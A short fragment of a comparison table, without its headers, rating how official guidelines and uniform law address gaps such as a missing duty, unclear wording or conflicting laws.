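| Official guidelines | No | Yes, if the wording is unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Uniform law | Only if it adds the missing duty | Partly, if the dispute comes from conflicting laws | No | No |
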